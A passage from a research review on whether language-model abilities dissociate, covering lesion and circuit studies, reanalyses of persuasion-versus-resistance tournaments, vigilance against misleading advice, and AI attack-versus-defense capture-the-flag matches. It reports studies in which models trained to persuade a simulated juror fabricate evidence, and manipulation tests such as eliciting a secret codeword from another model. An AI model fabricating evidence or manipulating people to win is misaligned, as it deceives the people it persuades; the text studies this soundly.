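| Aimed at fixing | Mild | 69 | 36 |
| Random | Mild | 69 | 49 |
| Aimed at finding | Strong | 25 | 30 |
| Aimed at fixing | Strong | 48 | 8 |
| Random | Strong | 50 | 32 |

The mild lesions show a double dissociation if equivalence tests confirm that the one-point losses are negligible. The original model also beats both of these altered copies on both tests, so the three models' scores form a reversed association, which a single underlying variable cannot explain.

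The strong lesion aimed at finding also lowered fixing by 20 points, but silencing random parts lowered fixing by 18 points, so nearly all of that loss was general damage. Researchers who tried only the strong lesions might have concluded that the abilities cannot be separated.

Each lesion also needs repeating with different random seeds, and the number of repetitions is the sample size for a claim about that kind of lesion.

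A control lesion with the same number of neurons as the targeted lesion may still not be comparable to it. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note that some neurons (a model's smallest processing units) have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Just storing these values less precisely can ruin a model. A targeted lesion that includes such neurons will do more harm than a random lesion of the same number of neurons, whatever ability it was aimed at. Setting neurons to zero can also put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so Hanna and colleagues prefer to replace the neurons' values with values from a similar input.

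Four outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Each alteration changes its target and spares the other ability | The abilities can change separately in this model |
| Each alteration changes both abilities | A shared mechanism, or alterations too crude to separate two mechanisms |
| Only one of the alterations spares the other ability | One ability depends on the other, or one test is more sensitive to damage |
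| An alteration does not change its target | Nothing, because the alteration failed |

A one-way result would be natural for debugging, because a model usually has to find a bug before it can fix it. Damaging its ability to find bugs might therefore lower both scores, while damaging its ability to fix them might lower only the fixing score.

### Silencing the neurons behind 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models from four families, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

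Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, Han and colleagues estimated

importance = (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer

They then took the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task, replaced their activity with their activity on the other problem in the pair, and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy.

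| Neurons important for | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Every lesion affected the same share of neurons, so the lesions aimed at one domain serve as controls for those aimed at the others. This is good evidence that a lesion can impair language without impairing reasoning, and vice versa.

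Han and colleagues report average drops of 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them, but these overall averages make the separation look more uniform than it is. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks, so it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within domains would be 19.1%. The average drop within social reasoning was less than half of that.

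Some tasks in the same domain are also very similar. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these". The neurons may therefore be for narrower skills than "language" or "formal reasoning", or they may respond to a domain's vocabulary. Han and colleagues tested the vocabulary explanation with GPT-2, an old model that cannot do the reasoning tasks. Its important neurons differed between language and everything else but not among the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that shared vocabulary does not explain the divisions among kinds of reasoning found in other models.

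The formula for importance also gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on both problems in a pair, even if the model could not solve either problem without it. For example, the method would miss a neuron that helps the model recognize any question as a question. It finds the neurons that carry the information separating one answer from another. These are largely different for different domains, but the domains could still share a great deal of other machinery.

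These results are compatible with a strong general factor across models, because developers may improve several separate sets of neurons at once.

### Comparing circuits

A lesion shows which parts of a model are necessary for a task. Hanna and colleagues also wanted to know which parts are sufficient, so they looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections that preserves most of a model's performance on a task even when all other connections carry information from a different version of the problem. They used the smallest circuits they could find that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

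Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". The other five tested what people use language for, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. They call the first kind of ability formal and the second functional.

Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Transfer is the share of performance on one task that another task's circuit preserves. The table gives the medians.

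| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Overlap and transfer lead to different conclusions. The overlap between formal and functional tasks was no lower than the overlap among functional tasks, which gives little sign of a separate network for the form of language. But transfer was lower between the groups than within them, and when the researchers clustered the tasks by transfer, the formal tasks formed a separate group.

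Two random circuits that each contained 2% of a model's connections would overlap by only about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.11 is larger than it sounds. Differences in size also limit overlap. The circuit for verb agreement averaged 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for remembering the colors of objects averaged 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, they would overlap by only 0.24.

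The low transfer within each group is a bigger problem. A circuit for one formal task typically preserved just 11% of performance on another. By that standard, agreement and word meaning are also distinct abilities, and "the form of language" is not a single ability to compare with reasoning. The same problem arises when two tests of persuasion disagree. Low transfer between the groups is therefore only limited evidence that they reflect two distinct abilities.

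### Language and arithmetic

A difference in wording can also make two abilities look separate inside a model. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the input was ordinary language or an arithmetic problem. The classifier was right every time in every layer after the embedding layer, which converts words to numbers.

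But classifiers could also perfectly separate problems written in numerals from the same kind of problem written in words, even though both require the same arithmetic, so perfect separation is weak evidence of separate abilities. The classifier also placed word problems, which need both abilities, on the language side in every layer. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention that harmed only one ability would be stronger evidence.

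In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, the same team (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) came closer to that standard by using circuits to compare ten tasks in five models. One task was to calculate 2 * 1 + 3, another was to calculate "two times one plus three", and a third was to write the expression out in words without calculating it. This design can separate the effect of wording from the effect of calculation.

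Kisako and colleagues found one circuit in Qwen3-8B for arithmetic problems written in numerals and one for problems written in words. On the problems in words, the numeral circuit did 93% as well as the circuit found for them, so wording made little difference to calculation. They conclude that the circuits for arithmetic and language are largely separate.

The published transfer scores support this conclusion in only one direction. The table compares arithmetic in numerals with three language tasks: verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and naming a word's category. Each percentage is the average performance of the borrowed circuits relative to that of the task's own circuit.

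| Model | Arithmetic circuit on language tasks | Language circuits on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −4% | 15% |

In four of the five models, language circuits preserved a substantial part of what the arithmetic circuit did. Arithmetic may use some of the same connections as language, or almost any circuit of that size may carry enough information about the numbers to help. Testing random circuits of the same size would show which explanation is right.

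The rule for choosing a circuit's size can also determine whether a researcher finds substantial or limited sharing between writing an expression out in words and calculating it. The scores above come from circuits that contain the top 2.5% of connections. In Qwen3-8B, circuits of that size preserved 98% of performance on writing but only 60% on calculation. The writing circuit probably included connections it did not need, and it did 80% as well at calculation as the calculation circuit. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of performance on each task, the writing circuits transferred less to other tasks.

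Kisako and colleagues also warn that a few shared connections may matter far out of proportion to their number. Two abilities could therefore have low overlap and still depend heavily on the same parts.

### Lesions modeled on aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes attempts to produce each type in 11 models by silencing attention heads, the components that move information between words.

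The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients with aphasia and healthy speakers. They searched for sets of attention heads that, when silenced, made a model's retelling of Cinderella or instructions for making a sandwich resemble a chosen type of aphasia. The search, which also targeted aphasia in general, succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts.

These lesions were much less specific than they seemed. Given new prompts, the damaged models produced answers of the intended type in only 1 of 184 cases. They also did worse in general, and their median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions fell from 8.5 to 4. The search had found lesions that made one answer look like the intended type. Selecting cases in this way can also create a dissociation.

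Steering, a different alteration, worked better. The researchers recorded a model's average internal activity as it read patients' transcripts, subtracted its average activity on healthy speakers' transcripts, and added the difference to its activity as it wrote. Two experts labeled seven models' answers to new prompts, and a label counted if either expert gave it. After steering toward Broca's aphasia, 44 of 76 answers were labeled Broca-like and 9 Wernicke-like. After steering toward Wernicke's, 44 of 77 were labeled Wernicke-like and 13 Broca-like.

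The two steering directions overlapped heavily. The median cosine of the angle between them was 0.79 to 0.90, depending on the model and task, where 1 would mean the same direction. But if two directions have a cosine of c, the part of each that is perpendicular to the other has a length of

√(1 − c²)

as a share of the whole. For cosines of 0.79 and 0.90, this is 0.61 and 0.44. About half of each direction's length can therefore lie outside the other, which leaves plenty of room for different effects. Heavy overlap between mechanisms does not show that two behaviors must change together.

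However, these are differences in how the models write. Steering may make a model imitate the patients whose transcripts were used to derive the steering direction, without removing any ability.

The study also shows why controls matter. Removing a lesion's steering direction from the damaged model's activity stopped the answer from matching the target type for 53 of 54 lesions, but removing a random direction did the same for 50 or 51, so the result is not good evidence of a specific cure. Most answers were garbled after either change.

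*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers damaged attention components and feed-forward components, which process each word's representation separately, at the same layers and strengths in five small models. Both kinds of damage caused symptoms at similar rates (56.8% and 59.4% of responses). The mix of symptoms differed slightly but reliably, even after the researchers matched the overall amount of damage.

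Damaging a single layer of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, caused no detectable symptoms. Large models may have enough redundancy to compensate for minor damage, so an ability that survives it may still normally depend on the damaged part.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared a damaged model with 88 patients on naming 175 pictures. The model has no component for assembling speech sounds, so they predicted that it would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as the patients but would not match them on errors of sound. Across pictures, the model's responses correlated with the patients' at 0.32 to 0.50 in six of the eight response categories, but at only 0.11 and 0.08 in the two categories related to sound.

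The pattern is broadly as predicted, but the contrast is stronger for some categories than for others. The correlation was 0.32 for errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", and 0.11 for similar-sounding words, such as "mat" for "cat". If the two correlations were independent, this gap would have a p-value of about 0.05. Repeating the damage with 50 random seeds made the model's scores very reliable, but the number of pictures and patients stayed the same. The comparison is also better evidence about how people name pictures than about whether two of the model's abilities can change separately.

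### Damaged answers and intact abilities

Disabling part of a model can lower its score without removing the ability behind it. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers silenced language models' layers one at a time and tested the models on words with more than one meaning. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the difference between a word's internal representations in different contexts deteriorated along with the difference in the predicted next words. In Llama, the difference in representations largely survived while the difference in predictions collapsed. Someone who looked only at Llama's predictions might have concluded that it could no longer distinguish the meanings.

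In the debugging example, a lesion might only stop a model from giving line numbers, so researchers should retest the model with a different answer format.

Some pairs of scores also cannot dissociate in both directions, however the model is damaged. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, set out to test whether comprehension and production fail together in damaged language models. A model passed the production test if the correct word was the most probable in its whole vocabulary. It passed the comprehension test if it gave the correct word a higher probability than one wrong alternative.

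A model passes this production test when the correct word is more probable than all others, and it passes the comprehension test when that word is more probable than the alternative. Any model that passes the production test must therefore also pass the comprehension test on the same item, so no lesion could spare production and impair comprehension. Graded versions of the scores had a related problem, since both included the probability of the correct word and so tended to move together. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the result that had seemed to show a link between the two abilities. Before running such an experiment, researchers should check that each score could in principle fall while the other stays the same.

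### Selective training

Developers usually change abilities by training, and the same design applies, with an equal amount of training on unrelated text as the control.

Training can also create a separation. Suppose a developer trains a model to find bugs, and its score rises by 12 points on finding bugs and by 8 on fixing them. The developer then repeats the training with a penalty for any change in how the model fixes bugs, and the finding score rises by 9 points while the fixing score stays the same. The second result shows that the developer can improve finding alone, but it does not show that the two abilities were separate in the original model, because the penalty may have caused the model to develop a new way of finding bugs.

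Training without the penalty shows the developer what side effects to expect from ordinary practice, and training with it shows whether those effects can be avoided. If practice at finding had left fixing unchanged without the penalty, that would have been better evidence that the abilities were already separate.

The relation between two parts of a model can change even during ordinary training. Saldaña Ulloa compared the numbers a model uses to represent the words it reads with those it uses to choose the words it writes. In small models from the Pythia family, the two sets became more alike early in training, then less alike. Two mechanisms may therefore be separate in a finished model but not in an earlier version of it. Researchers who saved versions throughout training can lesion each one in the same way to find when the separation appeared.

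Later training can also change how readily lesions cause symptoms. In the small models studied in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, versions trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms after lesions than versions without this training, but the proportions of each kind of symptom were similar. If such training protected one ability more than another, the same lesion could produce a dissociation in the instruction-trained version but not in the earlier one, even though the abilities still depended on the same parts.

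## Persuasion and resistance to persuasion

There are good reasons to expect models that persuade well to resist persuasion well too. Both abilities involve predicting how an argument will affect someone, and more capable models may be better at both. But a developer could train a model to write compelling arguments without giving it any practice at rejecting them. Sakhawat and Sadab concluded from their tournament of eight models that the two abilities are independent. Their paper gives the average result for every pairing of models, so readers can check the conclusion in other ways.

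### How the tournament scored the models

In each game, the persuader had up to ten turns to get money from a victim holding $100. Grok 4.1 Fast read the victim's replies and counted only definite offers to hand over cash immediately. Grok was also a contestant, but a manual check of 45 transcripts found no errors in its verdicts. Each of the eight models played every other model five times as persuader and five times as victim, for 35 games in each role.

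All ratings started at 1,500. After each game, the persuader's rating changed by

24 × (share of the $100 obtained − share expected from the two ratings)

and the victim's rating changed by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Every game therefore yields one number that counts toward both abilities. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a listener's resistance as one minus the persuader's success rate. Under that definition, a model that plays its own listener gets two scores that always add up to one, so across models the scores would correlate at exactly −1. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that the original version of that test used the same model on both sides. Sakhawat and Sadab avoided the problem by having each model play both roles against other models.

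### Four correlations from the same games

Sakhawat and Sadab base their conclusion on the rank correlation of 0.33 between the ratings for persuading and resisting. But three of the eight persuasion ratings are almost tied, at 1,393 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,392 for GPT-5.2 and 1,390 for Grok. Reordering those three could put the rank correlation anywhere from 0.31 to 0.55. The ordinary correlation between the ratings, given in the paper's appendix, is 0.63.

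Another option is to use the amounts of money instead of the ratings. The first two columns below are averages calculated from the published results for each pairing. The last two are corrected for a bias explained below.

| Model | Won per game | Lost per game | Persuasion, corrected | Resistance, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $28.4 | $18.1 | +8.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $24.6 | $17.0 | +4.7 | +2.0 |
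| Llama 4 Maverick | $22.4 | $12.3 | +1.8 | +7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | $22.0 | $4.1 | +0.2 | +15.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $19.3 | $13.1 | −1.3 | +6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $18.7 | $21.4 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | $10.9 | $37.1 | −6.4 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | $10.7 | $33.7 | −7.0 | −13.1 |

The average amount a model won as persuader has a statistically significant correlation of 0.75 with the average amount it kept as victim (p = 0.03). The games that seemed to show that persuasion and resistance to persuasion are independent can therefore also suggest that they are strongly related.

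The paper's summary of how each victim fared does not fully match the results for each pairing. For example, the summary lists DeepSeek as the most successful persuader against all seven other models, but in the pairing results it is the most successful against only three. The average losses in the two sets of results differ noticeably only for the two Llama models, and using the summary's figures would lower the correlation from 0.75 to 0.73.

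### Correcting for models that never play themselves

The correlation of 0.75 is too high because no model played itself, which gave strong resisters easier opponents when they persuaded and weak resisters harder ones. Every persuader except GPT-5.2 faced GPT-5.2, the hardest victim to persuade, and every persuader except Mixtral faced Mixtral, the easiest. If persuasion and resistance were unrelated but varied equally across eight models, the lack of self-play alone would produce a correlation of 0.28. With the amounts of variation in this tournament, it would produce about 0.34.

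The psychologist David Kenny's social relations model corrects for this. Psychologists use it for groups in which everyone interacts with or rates everyone else, but not themselves. Applied to the tournament, it assumes that

amount won = overall average + persuader's effect + victim's effect + remainder

where the remainder includes chance and anything specific to the pairing. For eight models, the estimate of a persuader's effect is

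(49/48) × average won + (7/48) × average lost − (7/6) × overall average

For n models, the multipliers are (n − 1)²/(n(n − 2)), (n − 1)/(n(n − 2)) and (n − 1)/(n − 2). The middle term adjusts for models not playing against themselves. A model that often loses as a victim would have been an easy opponent for itself, so the adjustment raises its persuasion score.

GPT-5.2 won $22.0 per game, which is $2.4 above the overall average of $19.6. With the correction, its effect is

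(49/48) × 22.0 + (7/48) × 4.1 − (7/6) × 19.6 ≈ 0.2

so it was an almost exactly average persuader that had easier victims. Swapping the amounts won and lost gives the victim's effect, and reversing its sign gives resistance. The corrected scores for persuasion and resistance correlate at 0.56.

The table compares all four calculations. The last column leaves out Mixtral and Qwen3, the two weakest models at both tasks, but keeps the other models' games against them.

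| Calculation | All eight models | 95% interval | Without the two weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of ratings | 0.33 | −0.50 to 0.85 | −0.54 |
| Ordinary correlation of ratings | 0.63 | −0.13 to 0.93 | −0.39 |
| Average amounts won and kept | 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Amounts after the correction | 0.56 | −0.25 to 0.91 | −0.40 |

Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on two models, Mixtral and Qwen3. One explanation is that they are less capable in general and so do badly in both roles. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, which fits this explanation. The negative correlations among the other six models are not good evidence of a trade-off, because leaving out models that are bad at both tasks lowers the correlation, and with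 six models the interval around −0.39 runs from −0.91 to 0.61.

### How much of the difference is noise

The persuasion ratings span only 74 points, compared with 192 for resistance. On the usual chess scale, a persuader with DeepSeek's rating should win about $26 from an average victim, and one with Qwen3's rating about $19. They actually won about $28 and $11. The ratings understate the gap because every model started at 1,500 and 35 games were too few for the ratings to move far enough from there.

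The averages for individual pairings are noisy because each covers only five games. They differ from the predictions of Kenny's model by about $8 (one standard deviation). If we treat all of that as noise, each persuasion effect has a standard error of about $3, and the estimated reliability of the corrected scores is about 0.63 for persuasion and 0.91 for resistance. Without the two weakest models, the reliability of the persuasion scores falls to about 0.3, so most of the differences in persuasion among the other six could be due to chance.

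Correcting the correlation of 0.56 for noise raises it to about 0.7, with an interval from about −0.3 to above 1. The tournament results are therefore consistent with two unrelated abilities or with a single ability behind both scores. They do not support the claim that persuasion and resistance are independent, or even that they are distinct.

Noise also affects comparisons between individual models. Llama 4 took 34% of Llama 3.3's money, while Llama 3.3 took 9% of Llama 4's. Sakhawat and Sadab suggest that the newer model has learned defenses that the older one lacks. But the difference of 25 points is only about 2.1 standard errors. With 28 pairs of models, on average one would show a gap that large by chance even if all the pairs were evenly matched.

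### Nine tests of persuasion

Even a much larger tournament would not show whether winning money in this game reflects a general ability to persuade. To test this more broadly, Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them on the same 15 models. In different tests, the models had to rewrite a text to make it more convincing, talk a simulated person into eating less meat, or get another model to say a secret codeword without noticing.

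The nine tests agreed only weakly. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Eight of the tests were reliable, with reliabilities from 0.82 to 0.99. The ninth reached only 0.74, partly because of a limit on message length. Across the eight reliable tests, the average rank correlation between pairs was 0.25, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.50 that allows for the choice of models. Correcting for noise raised the average only to 0.29, even with the lowest plausible reliabilities, which give the largest correction.

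Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The main analysis scored a refusal as zero, so a model could rank low because it was unwilling to persuade, even if it was able to. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. The remaining attempts still included some in which a model avoided the task without openly refusing. In a test of convincing another model of a false fact, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that argued for the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of them, compared with 63% for the median model. This change in scoring raised the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

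The type of persuasion may matter too. Five of the reliable tests involve rational persuasion, which appeals openly to arguments and evidence. The other three involve manipulation, which means deceiving the listener or hiding the persuader's aim.

| Pair of tests | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Both rational persuasion | 0.56 |
| Both manipulation | 0.03 |
| One of each | 0.06 |

This division was one of 18 that the researchers tried. Its p-value was 0.036 before they corrected for the number of divisions and 0.39 afterward, so it is only a lead for further research.

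General capability may explain part of it. The rankings from most of the rational tests followed the models' scores on two standard benchmarks of knowledge and following instructions. The match was closest on a test adapted from *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a framework for measuring both how well models persuade and how easily they are persuaded. In the adapted version, a persuader and a listener exchange seven messages about a social or political claim, and the listener rates its support before and after. Across the 15 models, persuasion scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with capability, so comparing them with resistance scores would be almost the same as comparing general capability with resistance.

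### Which persuasion?

Two tests of persuasion have an average correlation of 0.25, lower than the 0.33 between persuasion and resistance in Sakhawat and Sadab's tournament. The two numbers come from different models, and both are uncertain. But they illustrate Campbell and Fiske's point that a low correlation between two traits is little evidence that they are distinct when different measures of one of them barely agree.

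The task most like the tournament is MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which a model has up to ten rounds to get money from a target holding $100. Its ranking of models correlated at only 0.18 with the average ranking from the other eight tests. The low correlation may be partly because two models refused almost every MakeMePay conversation. Even so, skill at getting money from another model may be weak evidence of an ability to change someone's political opinion.

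The choice of listener can matter even within one test. The test about eating less meat used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the models' rankings with the two correlated at −0.30. This gives little reason to treat the two sets of scores as measures of the same ability. It also doesn't show that persuading the two people takes opposite skills, because with 15 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.25.

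Agreement between tests was also weakest among the most capable models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran themselves, and 0.00 among the five more capable ones they accessed through developers' online services. The tests mostly give the smallest models low scores for persuasion, but they rank the strong models inconsistently. A laboratory deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how it compares with those strong models.

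A narrower claim would therefore be better, for example that the ability to win donations from another model is distinct from the ability to refuse to donate. Researchers could then test whether the result holds for measures of persuasion other than the donation game.

### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

The tournament's resistance scores may also partly measure a propensity to hold on to money. Victims never scored better by giving money away, so a model that refused every request would have received a perfect score. Yet the instructions allowed victims to spend money on anything they thought worthwhile, and 188 of the 199 games in which a persuader won money involved donations. A model inclined to give to charity would therefore seem easy to persuade.

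A better test includes arguments that the model should accept. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) did this for nine models with a framework called DuET-PD. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then faced three rounds of persuasion, in which the persuader argued for the right answer if the model had answered wrongly and for a wrong answer if it had answered correctly.

GPT-4o initially answered 55.9% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, correctly. It gave up 85% of its wrong answers when the persuader corrected them, which would raise its accuracy to 93.5%. It also gave up 51% of its right answers under misleading persuasion, which would lower its accuracy to 27.3%. This last figure is the share of all questions on which GPT-4o was still right, but the paper mistakenly describes it as the share of correct answers that GPT-4o kept, which was 49%.

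A model that resists misleading arguments may be discerning or just stubborn. If it never changed its mind, it would keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Its capability depends on the gap between how often it changes its answer in response to good arguments and how often it does so in response to bad ones, like the gap between the eager and cautious bug-finders' reactions to faulty files and their reactions to clean ones. If we apply the same bell curves to GPT-4o, its reactions to valid and misleading arguments were about one standard deviation apart, compared with two in the bug-finding example. This comparison is rough because the valid arguments came on questions GPT-4o had got wrong and the misleading ones on questions it had got right, and it may have been less sure of its wrong answers from the start.

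*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical diagnosis. In one experiment, a clinician repeats the same objection to the model's diagnosis, word for word, for ten turns. The repetition adds no evidence, so a model that eventually gives in is responding to pressure. The researchers count changes from wrong to correct separately from changes from correct to wrong, and also measure the effect on accuracy.

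If persuasion turned out to be unrelated to resistance, the reason could be that persuasion is an ability, while resistance, as measured, is mostly a tendency to stand firm. Testing whether persuasion correlates with good judgment about arguments would require scoring how models respond to both good and bad arguments.

### Vigilance and task performance

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) claim in *Under the Influence* that vigilance, the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice, is distinct from general skill at a task. Six models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal in an online marketplace without falling for a scam, and pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. Each model worked alone, with a helpful advisor, and with an advisor that tried to mislead it.

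On average, the models succeeded 71% of the time without advice, 91% with good advice and 31% with bad advice. Their success rates without advice and with bad advice had a correlation of 0.28 (p = 0.25). The October 2026 version of the paper concludes that performance is "surprisingly dissociable from vigilance".

That correlation uses 18 points, one for each combination of model and task, but they come from only six models. It also mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. For example, the models did best on the websites when working alone, but under bad advice they did best on the code. Recalculating from the published scores gives other results:

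| Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 18 points, as published | 0.28 |
| All 18 points, with each task's average removed | 0.42 |
| One average per model | 0.51 |
| Websites only | 0.54 |
| Online marketplace only | 0.09 |
| Code only | 0.04 |

With six models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.51 runs from −0.51 to 0.94. The models' average scores when working alone ranged only from 67% to 74%. With just 24 tasks, the standard error of each average is about 10 points if each task counts as a single independent attempt, so the models' real performance may have differed too little to correlate with anything. The study shows that bad advice can seriously mislead models that are good at a task, but it doesn't show that the models' skill is unrelated to their vigilance.

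Robinson and colleagues provide better evidence about why the models failed. When asked to estimate the value of the advised action on a scale from −1 to 1, the models averaged −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good advice. They could often recognize harmful advice but followed it anyway. Warning them that the advice might be manipulative raised their success when given bad advice by 18 points. A more elaborate system, which judged the advised action without showing the model the advisor's arguments, raised it by 36 points.

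Some of the models' poor resistance is a matter of propensity, because they did better with different instructions or tools. But the warning also lowered success under good advice by 16 points, and the more elaborate system lowered it by 17. Both made the models less likely to follow advice, good or bad, although success rose more under bad advice than it fell under good advice, especially with the more elaborate system.

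### What happens when training targets persuasion

None of these comparisons shows whether training a model to persuade would change its own resistance to persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. The models received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to convince another model, acting as a juror, that the accused was guilty. The reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in guilt increased.

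The training made Qwen3-4B more persuasive. With a skeptical juror who started at a 10% chance of conviction, it raised that chance by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterward. It also invented more evidence, with fabricated claims rising from about one per game to more than six.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognize these fabrications. They showed each model the case, the real evidence and a fabricated claim, and asked whether the claim was true. Versions from later in training accepted more of the same fabricated claims as true than earlier versions did. They made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately.

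Training aimed at persuasion can therefore weaken a model's ability to check claims against evidence, which could also make it easier to mislead. But recognizing its own fabrications differs from resisting another persuader. The error rate also covers only fabricated claims, so it would rise if the trained model became more inclined to call any statement true. Testing it on true statements as well would distinguish this bias from a weaker ability to check claims. Training another copy for just as long on an unrelated goal would show how much of the change came from practicing persuasion.

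Wei and colleagues also trained models in the other direction, but improving their ability to detect fabrications did not reliably make them persuade more honestly. A model may learn to recognize a false claim and still use it when the reward depends only on convincing the juror.

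## Offense and defense

Attacking a computer system and defending it are easier to compare than persuading and resisting persuasion, because researchers can give both sides the same flaw in the same program and check the result automatically. But debates about AI and cybersecurity often run together three questions:

- Do models score higher at attacking or at defending?
- Does AI help attackers or defenders more in the real world?
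- Are skill at attacking and skill at defending distinct abilities?

Only the last of these is a dissociation claim. Average scores depend on how hard the tasks are, and the real-world balance between attackers and defenders depends on much besides skill. For example, if a defender has an independent 95% chance of fixing each of 20 flaws, there is a 64% chance that at least one stays open, and an attacker may need only one. Fixes also take time to reach users, and *CyberBinGym* (2026) shows that a released fix can help attackers in the meantime, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI could therefore help attackers more even if every model were equally good at both roles.

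### Attack and defense in the same match

In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 matches of a capture-the-flag game. In each 15-minute match, two teams of AI agents defended identical machines while trying to break into each other's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the results for the 46 teams, with the published intervals for the attack rate minus each defense rate.

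| Measure | Teams | Rate | Attack minus defense, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defense: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | −45.5 to −6.7 points |
| Defense: also kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | −13.6 to 22.3 points |
| Defense: also kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% | −3.6 to 29.7 points |

Defense succeeded significantly more often than attack under the loosest definition (p = 0.0193). It succeeded less often under the two stricter definitions, but those differences were not significant (p = 0.81 and p = 0.21).

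The answer changes because the definitions measure different achievements. A team could patch one flaw and leave others open, or disrupt a service it was supposed to protect. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. According to the published match results, opponents broke into 8 of those 25 teams and 5 of the 21 that did not patch a flaw. Patching may still have helped, since a machine with obvious flaws may be easier both to patch and to attack.

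The strictest definition of defensive success also depends on the opponent. A team could get credit for keeping out an incompetent attacker, and every break-in counted as a success for the attacking team and ruled out full defensive success for the other.

Researchers could also define attack more strictly. Only six teams (13.0%) captured a flag, a file that proves access to a user's account, and only one (2.2%) captured the flag that requires full control of the machine. By either standard, even the strictest kind of defense succeeded more often than attack.

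Balassone and colleagues describe the nonsignificant results as "near-parity", but the intervals are too wide to support this. The intervals probably also understate the uncertainty, because the two teams in a match face the same kind of machine and affect each other's results. If we treat the 23 matches as the independent observations, the 90% interval for the attack rate minus the rate of defense with full availability runs from about −15 to 24 points. The two rates would therefore pass an equivalence test only with a margin of at least about 24 points, which is nearly as large as the attack rate.

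More matches would narrow the interval but would not show whether attack and defense are distinct abilities, because with only one model there are no differences between models to correlate.

### Shared and separate steps

Attack and defense have several steps in common:

| Step | Attack | Defense |
|---|---|---|
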